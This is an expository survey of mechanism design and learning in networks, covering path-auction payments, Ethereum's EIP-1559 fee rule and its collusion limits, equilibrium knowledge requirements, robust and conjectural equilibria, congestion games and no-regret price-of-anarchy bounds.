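Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz proved in *Frugality in Path Auctions* that any strategy-proof mechanism will sometimes pay at least half the VCG premium. Their proof considers two separate paths with n relays each. Every relay reports L/n, except for one on each path that reports ε more. There are n² ways to choose these two expensive relays, and the mechanism buys one of the two paths in each case. One path, say the upper one, must win in at least half of the cases. So for some choice of the expensive relay on the lower path, the upper path wins for at least n/2 choices of its own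 expensive relay.

Now keep the lower path's reports as they are in that case and let every relay on the upper path report L/n. The upper path still wins, because in a strategy-proof mechanism a relay cannot lose the job by lowering its report. But at least n/2 of its relays could each have reported ε more and still won. A strategy-proof mechanism must pay a winner the highest report that would still have won, so each of these relays receives at least L/n + ε. The total payment is at least L + nε/2, although the lower path costs only L + ε.

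The average bill can be much lower if the buyer knows the probability distribution from which each relay's cost comes. Elkind and colleagues found the mechanism with the lowest expected payment for this case, assuming that costs are independent and the distributions satisfy a mild condition. It replaces each reported cost x by a virtual cost,

x + F(x)/f(x),

where F(x) is the probability that the relay's cost is at most x, and f(x) is the probability density at x. The mechanism buys the path with the lowest total virtual cost, which need not be the cheapest path, and pays each relay on it the highest report with which it would still have won. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, so only the buyer needs to know the distributions.

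The saving arises because a VCG bonus reflects how far a single relay could raise its report before its path lost. For many distributions, an unusually high report has an enormous virtual cost, so the path would lose at a much lower report. Elkind and colleagues tested this on two separate paths of n relays with costs from an exponential distribution, in which high costs are rare. The payment to each relay on the winning path grew roughly in proportion to log n under their mechanism and to √n under VCG. If all costs between 0 and some maximum are equally likely, the best mechanism is VCG with a ban on reports above the maximum. The ban also limits collusion. With a maximum of 10, C could raise A's payment only to 7 and B's to 8.

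Feigenbaum and colleagues calculated VCG prices for the 5,773 provider networks in their Internet sample, assuming that every provider had a cost of 1 and that traffic was equal between all pairs. The average price was 1.44. About 64% of prices were exactly 1, which means that an equally cheap detour existed, and another 28% were 2. The highest price was 9. Extreme cases were rare because the Internet had so many alternative paths. Assuming equal costs also helps keep prices low, because a detour can cost more only if it passes through more providers. Feigenbaum and colleagues expected a similar pattern with unequal costs but did not calculate it. They also conjectured that high prices would not last, because other providers would have a reason to build competing links.

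### Ethereum's transaction fees

Providers do not use VCG prices, partly because they are unwilling to reveal their costs. Ethereum, a large open network, does use a different payment rule from mechanism design. It is a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. Users submit transactions, and every 12 seconds one of the computers, which this literature calls the miner, gathers some of them into a block of limited size. Here the users are buyers, and their private information is how much they value a place in the block.

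Originally, each Ethereum user named a fee and paid it if the transaction went through. In such a first-price auction, nobody wants to bid their true value, and the best bid depends on what others bid. Ethereum switched to a rule called EIP-1559 in August 2021. *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026) lists Arbitrum, Base, Optimism and Avalanche among the other blockchains that have adopted variants of it.

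Under this rule the protocol sets a base fee for each unit of gas, a measure of the computing resources that a transaction uses. If the last block used g units and the target is T, the protocol multiplies the base fee by

1 + (g − T)/(8T).

A block that uses twice the target raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty block lowers it by 12.5%. The target recently doubled from 15 million to 30 million units, according to *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026). The protocol burns (destroys) the base fee instead of giving it to the miner. Users can add a tip, which the miner keeps.

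In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020), Roughgarden analysed EIP-1559 before its launch. He found that if the base fee is high enough that the block has room for everyone willing to pay it, users do best to bid honestly, the miner does best to follow the rules, and the miner and users cannot gain by making a private deal.

The user then faces a fixed price and should submit a transaction if it is worth at least that much. A miner must pay the base fee on any fake transactions they add and earns nothing by leaving out real ones. Burning the fee prevents private deals. Suppose the base fee is 5 and a transaction is worth only 3 to its user. If the miner kept the fee, the two could agree on a secret refund of 3 and both would gain. Since the protocol destroys the 5, including the transaction leaves them 2 worse off in total.

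If the base fee is far too low, more users want a place in the block than it can hold, so they compete through tips and the first-price auction returns. Roughgarden also considered a version in which users cannot freely choose their tips. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) explains that honest bidding is then always optimal, but private deals become profitable when the base fee is too low. The new rule seems to have helped in practice. *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (2026) cites several studies that found steadier fees than under the old auction.

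Chung and Shi showed in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) that the weakness in full blocks is unavoidable. According to Gafni's summary of the result in *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025), no mechanism can both make honest bidding optimal for users and rule out profitable deals between the miner and a single user. The theorem applies to blocks of limited size and excludes trivial mechanisms that never accept a transaction. It does not conflict with Roughgarden's result, which covers blocks with room for everyone willing to pay.

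Gafni asked how many users a profitable deal with the miner requires, since a large group would struggle to coordinate when blocks are only 12 seconds apart. He proved that, under a mild assumption about how the mechanism breaks ties, any mechanism that allows a profitable deal between the miner and some group of users also allows one with at most two users. He first splits the group's plan into steps in which only one user changes their bid, and shows that at least one step must benefit the group. That step may still need several partners. For example, if the user changing their bid loses 10 and three others gain 4 each, the group gains overall, but that user and any one partner together lose. Gafni therefore divides the change of bid into smaller steps until he finds one in which a single partner gains more than the user changing their bid loses.

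C's trick has a counterpart here too. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the runner-up can raise the winner's price at no cost. Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, study mechanisms in which nobody can harm an honest participant without also harming themselves. They proved that a single miner cannot run a mechanism with all four of the following properties, though any three are possible:

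- honest bidding is optimal for users
- following the rules is optimal for the miner
- the miner and a user cannot jointly harm others at no cost to themselves
- the miner earns something from fees

All four become possible if the mechanism uses some randomness and a committee of at least three miners, fewer than half of them dishonest, uses cryptography to compute the result jointly. A coalition may still profit under this mechanism, but not at the expense of honest participants.

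Most of these results treat each block as a separate game, although the base fee links every block to the next. Berger and colleagues examine what a user could do over a longer period, such as a month. The cheapest way to use a large amount of gas is typically to wait until the base fee falls to its minimum, use exactly the target amount to keep it there, and fill every block to the limit only near the end. They use the cost of this strategy to work out how quickly the fee must react to make sustained overuse unaffordable. They make no assumption about demand.

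In *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024), Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg found a problem that Roughgarden's tests do not cover. A miner can announce that nobody gets into the block without paying an extra $5 privately. If even one user pays, the miner gains. Burning the base fee does not prevent this, because the $5 is a separate payment, which users on Ethereum could pay as a tip. They proved that no mechanism, even one that uses cryptography, can pass all three tests and also remove the miner's incentive to make such threats.

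In *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025) then dropped the test for private deals and asked what remains possible if bids are not encrypted. Without randomness, only fixed prices work, and they require unlimited room in the block. Randomized mechanisms can work with limited room, but the one they constructed is complex and probably impractical. In either case, the protocol needs an estimate of the probability distribution of users' values that is as accurate as the miner's. It might compute one from past blocks, but a miner may learn of a surge in demand from elsewhere, such as a social media post announcing a sale of digital collectibles.

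## What each user must know about the others

The fee mechanisms of Ganesh and colleagues work only if the protocol can estimate how much users value a place in the block, but a relay facing VCG prices doesn't need to know anything about the other relays. Most results in game theory require an amount of knowledge between these two extremes. Solution concepts, the standards for what counts as a stable outcome, can be ranked by how much knowledge they require.

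| Solution concept | What a user must know about the others | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | Nothing | Reporting a cost to a VCG mechanism with an obedient centre |
| Ex post equilibrium | That they follow their equilibrium strategies | Following Shneidman and Parkes's routing protocol |
| Bayesian equilibrium | Also the probabilities of their types | Bidding in Ethereum's old first-price auction |
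| Nash equilibrium with known payoffs | Also their actual payoffs | Sharing a radio channel by transmitting at random |

Players in an ex post equilibrium would keep their strategies even after learning everyone's type, whereas in a Bayesian equilibrium each strategy is best only on average over the types the other players might have. Dominant strategies always form an ex post equilibrium, and an ex post equilibrium is a Bayesian equilibrium whatever the probabilities of the types. If a provider learns a rival's cost from the messages it passes on, it may have reason to change its strategy in a Bayesian equilibrium, but not in an ex post one.

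The radio channel illustrates how much knowledge the last row can require. If the devices have different transmission costs c₁ and c₂, device 1 must transmit with probability 1 − c₂ in the mixed equilibrium, because that probability makes device 2 indifferent. Device 1 therefore needs to know device 2's cost, and its own cost does not affect the probability.

### When knowledge leads to equilibrium

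Users who know the payoffs may still fail to reach an equilibrium. On the radio channel, even if both devices know the whole game and reason perfectly, they may both transmit because each expects the other to stay silent.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players need to know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, so each choice is a best response to the rest.

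Players who choose simultaneously can only assign probabilities to the others' choices. These probabilities are called conjectures. In a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, if each player knows the payoffs, knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational. The probabilities describe what each player expects of the other, so neither has to choose at random.

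With three or more players, two of them might hold different conjectures about a third. Aumann and Brandenburger rule this out by assuming that the players share a common prior and that their conjectures are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Each player must also know the payoffs and know that all the players are rational, but these facts need not be common knowledge.

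These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium in other ways, such as learning from experience. But the conditions show how much players must know to reach one by reasoning alone. Su and van der Schaar (2008) observe in *Decentralized Knowledge and Learning in Strategic Multi-user Communication* that common knowledge is difficult to attain in communication networks, where information is scattered and often private.

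### A shared link with a private fallback

Suppose two users each choose between a shared link and a private fallback. The shared link takes 1 unit of time if only one user chooses it and 3 if both do. Each user's fallback takes t, which may differ between the users.

If both users know that each fallback takes 2.5, there are two pure equilibria, and in each exactly one user takes the shared link. The other takes its fallback because it prefers a delay of 2.5 to a collision, which would take 3.

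Now suppose each user knows only their own t, and both know that each t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4. A user who thinks the other will take the shared link with probability q expects a delay of 1 + 2q there, and so takes it only if t is longer than that. If both apply the same threshold T, then q = 1 − T/4, and the threshold must satisfy

T = 1 + 2(1 − T/4),

which gives T = 2. If both users happen to have a fallback of 2.5, both take the shared link and wait 3 units. Neither has made a mistake, because the link's expected delay was only 2. But no pure equilibrium with full information allows this collision.

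If t instead lies between 0 and 2, the other user is less likely to need the link. The condition becomes T = 1 + 2(1 − T/2), so T = 1.5. A user with a fallback of 1.8 should stay off the link under the first distribution and take it under the second, although only the other user's likely position has changed.

No ex post equilibrium exists under the first distribution. A user whose fallback takes more than 3 always does best on the shared link, and one whose fallback takes less than 1 always does best to avoid it. A user with a fallback of 2 should therefore avoid the link if the others' fallbacks take more than 3, but use it if they take less than 1. That user cannot tell which case applies, and neither choice is best in both.

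Mistaken probabilities increase the users' average delay. If t really lies between 0 and 4 but both users think the maximum is 2, they take the shared link too often, and their average delay is 1.69 instead of 1.5. If t really lies between 0 and 2 but both think the maximum is 4, they take the shared link only when t exceeds 2. They therefore never use it, and their average delay is 1 instead of 0.94.

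Even users who know the correct probabilities may not know what to do. Under the narrower distribution, any two thresholds between 1 and 2 that add up to 3 form an equilibrium. For example, one user may take the link whenever t exceeds 1 while the other never takes it. Phan, van der Schaar and Zame, in *Secret Information in Communications Networks*, suggest that when there are several equilibria, a network manager could recommend one. No user would then gain by being the only one to ignore the recommendation.

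### The common prior and its critics

The calculation above needed only one probability distribution, but a user's best choice can depend on an infinite series of beliefs: what they believe about the other's fallback, what the other believes about theirs, what they believe about that belief, and so on. John Harsanyi found a way to avoid specifying each of these separately in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968. In his model, everyone's type is drawn at random from a common prior, and each player learns only their own. All further beliefs follow from the rules of probability. Players may still have different beliefs, but only because they have received different information.

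A common prior can greatly help a designer who shares it. Suppose a buyer needs one of two relays. Each relay's cost is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the two costs are the same three times out of four. The VCG mechanism hires the cheaper relay and pays it the cost that the other reported. A relay makes a profit, of 2, only if its cost is 1 and the other's is 3. The expected profit is therefore 0.5 for a low-cost relay and zero for a high-cost one.

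The buyer can take back the 0.5 by requiring each relay to accept a side bet. The relay pays the buyer 0.75 if the other relay reports a cost of 1, and receives 0.25 if the other reports 3. A low-cost relay loses 0.5 on this bet on average, because it usually faces another low-cost relay, and a high-cost relay breaks even. A relay's own report does not affect its bet, so honest reporting remains a dominant strategy. On average, the buyer pays only the true cost of the job.

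Crémer and McLean proved a general version in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). A seller who knows the prior can leave bidders with no expected profit if no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of the beliefs of the same bidder's other types. Making honesty a dominant strategy requires a somewhat stronger condition. Both conditions require bidders' types to be correlated, but the correlation can be slight.

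This result is usually read as a warning about the model. If the relays' costs actually match 80% of the time, a low-cost relay loses 0.15 on average by taking part, so it will refuse. If the costs match only 51% of the time and the buyer knows this, the same method still works in theory, but a relay has to risk about 25 on a job that costs at most 3. The method also assumes relays can afford such losses and do not mind the risk.

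The economist Robert Wilson had made the underlying objection in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of Trading Processes* (1987). He argued that players may well have common knowledge of the rules of trading, but that game theorists are wrong to assume that one player's probabilities about another are common knowledge too. He expected game theory to progress by relying on less and less common knowledge. Economists now call this programme the Wilson doctrine.

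### Mechanisms that work whatever users believe

Bergemann and Morris (2005) took up this programme in *Robust Mechanism Design*, asking when a designer can achieve a goal in Bayesian equilibrium whatever the players believe about one another's types and beliefs, with or without a common prior. In two important settings, this is possible exactly when some mechanism achieves the goal with honest reporting as an ex post equilibrium. In the first, the goal prescribes exactly one outcome for each combination of types. In the second, utility is quasi-linear and payments are unrestricted.

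When each player's utility depends only on the outcome and their own type, as a relay's does, honest reporting is a dominant strategy whenever it is an ex post equilibrium. This is because a false report by another player has the same effect as an honest report by a player of a different type. A designer in this setting who distrusts the prior therefore loses nothing by considering only strategy-proof mechanisms.

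The equivalence can fail if the payments must add up to zero. This restriction matters for networks because VCG payments generally do not add up to zero.

Such a mechanism can reduce the average delay in the shared-link example. Suppose both users report their t, and the one with the longer fallback gets sole use of the link, provided that it saves time. The winner pays the time the other would have saved by having the link alone. With fallbacks of 2.5 and 2, for example, the first user takes the link and pays 1. This is a VCG mechanism, so honesty is a dominant strategy and neither user needs a prior. With t between 0 and 4, the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.16. Even if the payments, measured in units of delay, are lost to the users, their average cost is 1.44, still below 1.5. But the users need someone to run the auction, collect the money and keep the loser off the link.

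### One user with secret knowledge

Network users often differ in how much they can observe. Phan and colleagues note that economists would normally model a possible eavesdropper by giving every user the same prior probability that one exists. In their own model, one user sees the congestion caused by the others, who do not suspect that anyone can see it.

In the shared-link example with t between 0 and 4, suppose user 1 can secretly see whether user 2 has taken the link. User 1 then takes the link if it is free and t exceeds 1, or if it is occupied and t exceeds 3. User 1's average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.375. User 2 doesn't know about this but gains more, with its average delay falling from 1.5 to 1.25, because user 1 now usually stays off the link when user 2 is on it.

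User 1 gains only if user 2 doesn't know that user 1 can look first. If user 2 does know, it expects fewer collisions and lowers its threshold from 2 to 1.5. User 1 then finds the link occupied more often, and the average delay returns to exactly 1.5. Phan and colleagues note that information can even harm its owner if others know about it.

The model covers a network of any size, in which users draw their types independently from a known distribution and the cost of congestion depends on the average sending rate. With N other users, the secret observer's expected gain is at most a constant times N^(−1/3). The effect on each other user, good or bad, is at most a constant times N^(−4/3), so the total effect on them also shrinks as the network grows. In a large network, average congestion is close to what the known distribution predicts, so observing it reveals little, and a single user has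 little influence on the average. In simulations with up to 500 users, both effects shrank much faster than these bounds guarantee, and in some cases the observer's presence helped the others.

This reassurance is limited because the model assumes capacity grows in proportion to the number of users, and includes only one observer, who wants good service and does not want to do damage.

A user who moves first can also benefit from knowing more than the other user. In an example by Su and van der Schaar, two radio users each have two channels. Each user can spread its power over both channels or concentrate it on one. If both concentrate it, they use different channels. The first number in each cell is user 1's data rate.

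| | User 2 spreads | User 2 concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 spreads | 2.83, 2.42 | 3.59, 2.12 |
| User 1 concentrates | 2.12, 3.22 | 3.46, 3.46 |

Spreading is a dominant strategy for user 1, and user 2's best response is to spread too. If user 1 knows user 2's data rates and that user 2 will respond to whatever user 1 does, user 1 can do better by concentrating. User 2 then concentrates too, and both get a rate of 3.46. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses first, anticipating the others' best responses. User 1 must keep concentrating, even though switching back to spreading would raise its rate to 3.59 until user 2 reacted.

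Su and van der Schaar also simulated a version with many frequencies and randomly generated channels. On average, the informed user's data rate was 16.4% higher than in the Nash equilibrium, and the uninformed user's was 74% higher. The informed user needed to know the strength of every channel and the other user's decision rule.

### Conjectures about how rivals react

A user who knows neither the others' payoffs nor their probabilities may still have a rough idea of how they will react. *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (Su and van der Schaar, 2009) bases an equilibrium on such ideas. In a simple case of the model, users share a link with a capacity of 1, and each user's utility is their sending rate multiplied by the unused capacity, which is the same as the rate divided by the average delay.

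Each user believes that sending one more unit will reduce the unused capacity by λ units. In a conjectural equilibrium, each user chooses the best rate given this belief, and the unused capacity matches what the user expected at that rate. The user may still be wrong about what would happen at other rates.

With λ = 1, users expect no reaction from the others, and the result is the Nash equilibrium, in which two users each send 1/3 and get a utility of 1/9. With λ = 2, each expects the other to match any increase. Both then send 1/4 and get 1/8, the highest utility that two equal users can both have. If they are even more cautious, their utility falls. With λ = 10, each sends 1/12 and gets about 0.07, less than in the Nash equilibrium. In general, the outcome is efficient only if the users' values of 1/λ add up to 1.

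Cautious beliefs also make the network more stable. If all users adjust simultaneously to the latest unused capacity, users with λ = 1 settle down only if there are at most two of them. Users whose beliefs lead to an efficient outcome always settle down.

Su and van der Schaar proved that every outcome in which all users have positive utility is a conjectural equilibrium for some set of beliefs. This is a weakness of the concept, because nobody can use it to predict an outcome without first specifying the beliefs.

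The helpful beliefs may also be false, in which case the efficient outcome lasts only as long as users do not test them. In the example with λ = 2, if user 1 raises their rate and keeps it there, user 2 sees less unused capacity and sends less, although user 1 expected them to send more. If user 1 discovers this by experiment, their best choice is to double their rate to 1/2. User 2 then cuts their rate to 1/6, user 1's utility rises from 0.125 to 0.167, and user 2's drops to 0.056.

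*Dynamic Conjectures in Random Access Networks Using Bio-inspired Learning* (Su and van der Schaar, 2009) applies the same idea to devices on a shared radio channel where transmitting carries no penalty. A selfish device that expects the others not to react may as well transmit all the time, and if two or more do so, nothing gets through. In the proposed scheme, a device estimates how often the others are silent by counting the time slots between idle ones, and assumes that the channel will become busier if it transmits more often. Here too, every achievable combination of data rates, including the efficient ones, is a conjectural equilibrium for some beliefs.

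The scheme's designers choose the form of these beliefs and build them into the devices. Su and van der Schaar justify the beliefs by arguing that the devices will probably meet again, so it would be unwise for them to ignore each other's reactions. If two devices that each transmit half the time met only once, one could double its own throughput by transmitting all the time.

### Planning for the worst

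Users can also do without prior probabilities by preparing for the worst case. In a robust equilibrium, each user knows only the range in which some quantity lies, and chooses the strategy that gives the best result if the quantity takes its most harmful value. Users must still respond to what the others do.

This caution can benefit everyone. In the shared-link example with t between 0 and 4, the equilibrium threshold of 2 is too low, because users ignore the delay that they impose on each other. A threshold of 2.5 would minimize the average delay, at 1.44 instead of 1.5. Now suppose users know only that a collision will cause a delay of between 1 and 5, while the true figure is still 3. Planning for 5, they set the threshold so that

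T = 1 + 4(1 − T/4),

which gives exactly 2.5. Their ignorance has made them as considerate as a planner would want. But if they fear a delay of 9, the threshold rises to 3 and the average delay is back at 1.5. With still greater fears the outcome is worse than with full knowledge, as users leave the link empty too often.

*Robust Rate-Maximization Game Under Bounded Channel Uncertainty* (Anandkumar et al., 2010) finds a similar effect among radio users who divide their power among several frequencies. Without uncertainty, a selfish user puts most power where noise and interference are lowest. In the robust version, the user knows the interference strength only to within ε. For two users, this adds a penalty on each frequency equal to ε times the rival's power there. Each user therefore shifts power away from frequencies that the other uses heavily.

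Suppose two users each divide one unit of power between two frequencies. Each receives 20% of the rival's power as interference on their better frequency and 40% on the other, and the better frequency is different for each user. With exact knowledge, each user puts 57% of their power on their better frequency, which rises to 75% with ε = 0.5. If the noise is 0.01, this shift raises each user's data rate from 4.28 to 4.61 bits per symbol, compared with 6.66 if they separated completely. If the noise is 1, interference matters little and the users have less to gain by avoiding each other, so the shift lowers the data rate slightly, from 1.04 to 1.03.

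Anandkumar and colleagues proved that the effect of uncertainty depends on interference in this way for two users with two frequencies. With a very large number of frequencies, greater uncertainty never makes two users overlap more, and cannot reduce their total data rate if interference is strong enough. In simulations with more users, averaged over 5,000 random channels, robust users with imperfect knowledge achieved a higher total rate than ordinary selfish users with perfect knowledge, but took longer to settle down. The robust users know less about the channels, but in the model everyone's division of power is public, which is more information than some earlier models required.

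*Robust Game-Theoretic Algorithms for Distributed Resource Allocation in Wireless Communications* (Anandkumar, 2011) attributes the improvement to users acting less greedily when the Nash equilibrium is quite inefficient. If the equilibrium is already close to efficient, there is little room for caution to improve it.

*Robust Additively Coupled Games* (Parsaeefard, Sharafat and van der Schaar, 2011) reports a less favourable result for a wider class of games. If users affect one another weakly enough to guarantee a single equilibrium, total utility under uncertainty is never higher than with exact knowledge. Part of the loss arises because the paper defines a robust user's utility as what the user gets under the worst error.

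When a game has several equilibria, uncertainty can move users from one to another. In one example, total utility rose from 3.02 to 3.08. But in simulations of strong interference, total utility was higher than without uncertainty when the error was 10%, and much lower when it was 20%. A designer therefore cannot count on more uncertainty to improve the outcome.

Anandkumar and colleagues suggest imposing the penalty deliberately even when users know the channels exactly, with the designer choosing ε. The penalty would then discourage users from using frequencies that others occupy. But unlike uncertain users, users with exact knowledge could raise their own data rates by ignoring the penalty, so someone would have to enforce it.

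## Users who learn instead of knowing

Fudenberg and Levine note in *Whither Game Theory* that commuters find a good route by trial and error, since they could not work out what every other driver will do. Most economists now think that people arrive at a Nash equilibrium, if at all, through learning, imitation or evolution. A network user can learn by comparing their own delays on different routes, without knowing who the other users are or what they want. Whether this leads to an equilibrium depends on the game.

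### Why selfish improvements come to an end

In a congestion game, each user chooses a set of links, such as a route, and the delay on each link depends only on how many users choose it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that they always have an equilibrium in pure strategies.

Suppose three users each choose between links A and B. Link A takes 1, 2 or 3 units of time with one, two or three users, and link B always takes 2.5. Rosenthal's proof uses a number now known as the potential. To calculate it, let the users join their links one at a time and add up the delay that each would find on arrival:

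Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ)],

where xₑ is the number of users on link e and cₑ(k) is the link's delay with k users.

| Users on A | Users on B | Potential | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

If everyone starts on B, the first user to move to A cuts their delay from 2.5 to 1, and the potential also falls by 1.5. The second user to move cuts their delay from 2.5 to 2, and the potential falls by 0.5. The third would have a delay of 3 on A, so they stay on B and play reaches an equilibrium. The second move raises the total delay from 6 to 6.5 because it slows down the user already on A, and the potential does not include this harm to others.

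In every congestion game, when a user switches to a faster route, the potential falls by the delay the user saves. Leaving a link with x users removes the last term of that link's sum, c(x), which is the delay the user had there. Joining a link with x users adds c(x + 1), the delay the user will have there. Switching routes adds and removes several such terms. Since each improvement lowers the potential, play can never return to an earlier combination of routes. There are only finitely many combinations, so improvements must stop, and they stop only when no user can gain by switching. Godfrey's three provider networks can keep changing routes forever, so they have no potential.

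The argument requires users to move one at a time. If all three users on B switch to the empty link A together, each has a delay of 3. They then all prefer B and can switch back and forth indefinitely. All users must also have the same effect on a link. Roughgarden (2015) notes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that congestion games with users of different sizes may have no pure equilibrium. Even when both conditions hold, users in some large congestion games can make exponentially many improvements before play stops.

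### No simple rule works in every game

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) considers rules under which players continuously adjust their strategies in response to everyone's current strategies and their own payoffs, but not to other players' payoffs. It calls such rules uncoupled and proves that none guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if only games with a single equilibrium are considered. Most plausible models of learning are uncoupled, because it is much easier to see what others do than why they do it.

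One version of the proof uses a three-player game devised by James Jordan. In radio terms, three devices each choose between two channels. Device 1 can get interference only from device 2, device 2 only from device 3, and device 3 only from device 1. A device gets 1 if it chooses a different channel from the device that can interfere with it, and 0 otherwise. With two channels they cannot all succeed, and in the only equilibrium each device chooses each channel with probability 1/2.

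If a clear first channel becomes worth 1.5 to device 3, that device is indifferent between the channels only when device 1 uses the first channel 60% of the time. Device 1's equilibrium probability becomes 60%, while the other two devices stay at 50%. A rule that leads to equilibrium must therefore let device 1 stay at 60% when the others are at 50%.

But device 1's own payoffs have not changed, and an uncoupled rule ignores device 3's payoffs. Device 1 must therefore also stay at 60% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%. The same holds for each device and for every probability close to 50%, so no device corrects its own errors. All small disturbances can die out only if the devices on balance correct their own errors, so some grow.

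In Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest case, rational players who know their own payoffs and the others' choices are in equilibrium. Players who learn by uncoupled rules use the same information, but having it does not guarantee that they will reach equilibrium.

Some families of games are exceptions, including two-player games with a potential and two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, where a player's own payoffs reveal something about the other's. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) showed that an uncoupled rule can find a pure equilibrium in any game that has one if players experiment at random and remember the last two rounds. However, this is essentially a random search, which can take very long with many players.

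Roughgarden notes that finding a mixed equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, even when all the payoffs are known. A learning rule that reached equilibrium quickly in every game would be a fast way to compute one, so such a rule is unlikely to exist even if users share their payoffs.

### Learning without regret

Users can aim for low regret, a more modest goal than equilibrium. A user's average regret over a series of rounds is their average delay minus the average delay they would have had on the single best route, had the others made the same choices. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the others do. The three users who keep switching between A and B together are not using such an algorithm, because their average delay is 2.75 and any one of them would have averaged 2 by staying on A.

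One standard no-regret algorithm, often called multiplicative weights, works as follows.

1. Give each of the N routes a weight of 1.
2. Choose a route at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, multiply each route's weight by e^(−ηd), where d is the route's delay on a scale from 0 to 1 and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.
4. Return to step 2.

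With η = 0.1 and two routes whose delays are always 1 and 0, the user has a 27% chance of taking the slower route after ten rounds.

The sum of the weights explains why regret vanishes. It starts at N, and each round multiplies it by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the user's expected delay in that round. Let M be the user's total expected delay over T rounds and B the total delay on the best single route. The final sum is at least the best route's weight, e^(−ηB), so

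e^(−ηB) ≤ N·e^(−ηM + Tη²/8).

Taking logarithms gives

M − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With the best choice of η, the average regret is at most √(ln N / (2T)). For ten routes, this bound is 0.034 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0034 after 100,000.

Step 3 requires the delays on all routes, but most users see only their own. They can divide the delay they observe by the probability of choosing that route, and enter zero for the other routes. If a user takes a route 10% of the time and its delay is 0.3, they enter 3 one time in ten and zero otherwise, which averages to the true delay of 0.3. This makes learning slower, because the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of routes.

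If all users learn without regret, the long-run frequencies of their combined choices approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no user would do better on average by committing in advance to a single strategy. For example, two devices that take turns on a shared radio channel each get (1 − c)/2 per round on average, compared with 1/2 − c for always transmitting and nothing for always staying silent. Taking turns is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, because the devices' choices depend on each other.

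### The 5/2 bound without equilibrium

Roughgarden found that many bounds on the price of anarchy also hold for users who learn without regret. Let s be any combination of routes, s* the combination with the lowest total delay, Cᵢ user i's delay and C the total delay. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

for every s. Each term on the left is the delay that one user would have after switching alone to their route in s*. The condition limits how much users can slow one another down.

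If s is a Nash equilibrium, no user gains by such a switch, so

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

If μ is below 1, it follows that C(s) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(s*).

Now suppose every link has a delay of the form ax + b, and a particular link has z users in s and y users in s*. The sum on the left of the smoothness condition includes this link y times, each time with at most z + 1 users on it. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used the fact that, for all whole numbers y and z from zero up,

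y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

For y = 1 this reduces to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which is true of every whole number. Multiplying by a and adding by to the left-hand side and at least as much to the right gives

(a(z + 1) + b)y ≤ (5/3)(ay + b)y + (1/3)(az + b)z.

Summing over all links shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The proof of the 4/3 bound for very small users has the same form, with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4.

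Three users are enough to reach 5/2. Suppose there are six links, A₁, A₂, A₃, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and the delay on each equals its number of users. User 1 needs either A₁ and B₁, or A₂, A₃ and B₂. Users 2 and 3 have the same options with the link numbers shifted by one and two places respectively, so that 3 wraps round to 1. If all three users take their two-link option, each has a delay of 2. If all take their three-link option, every A link has two users and every B link has one, so each user has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A user who switched alone to the two-link option would be the third on one link and the second on the other, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, although everyone's delay is two and a half times what it could be.

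The derivation of λ/(1 − μ) uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to show that no user would gain by switching to their route in s*. No-regret users satisfy almost the same condition on average, because always taking that route would have reduced their average delay by no more than their average regret. The smoothness condition holds in every round, since it covers every combination of routes. Averaging over all rounds gives

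average total delay ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)]·C(s*) + (sum of the users' average regrets)/(1 − μ).

With linear delays, the second term is 1.5 times the users' combined average regret, which shrinks to zero as they learn. The average total delay is then at most 5/2 times the optimum, even if users never stop changing routes. Roughgarden also proved that smoothness gives the best possible worst-case bound for congestion games with any given set of delay functions, so replacing equilibrium with no-regret learning does not worsen the guarantee. But the guarantee applies to a network that stays the same long enough for users to learn.

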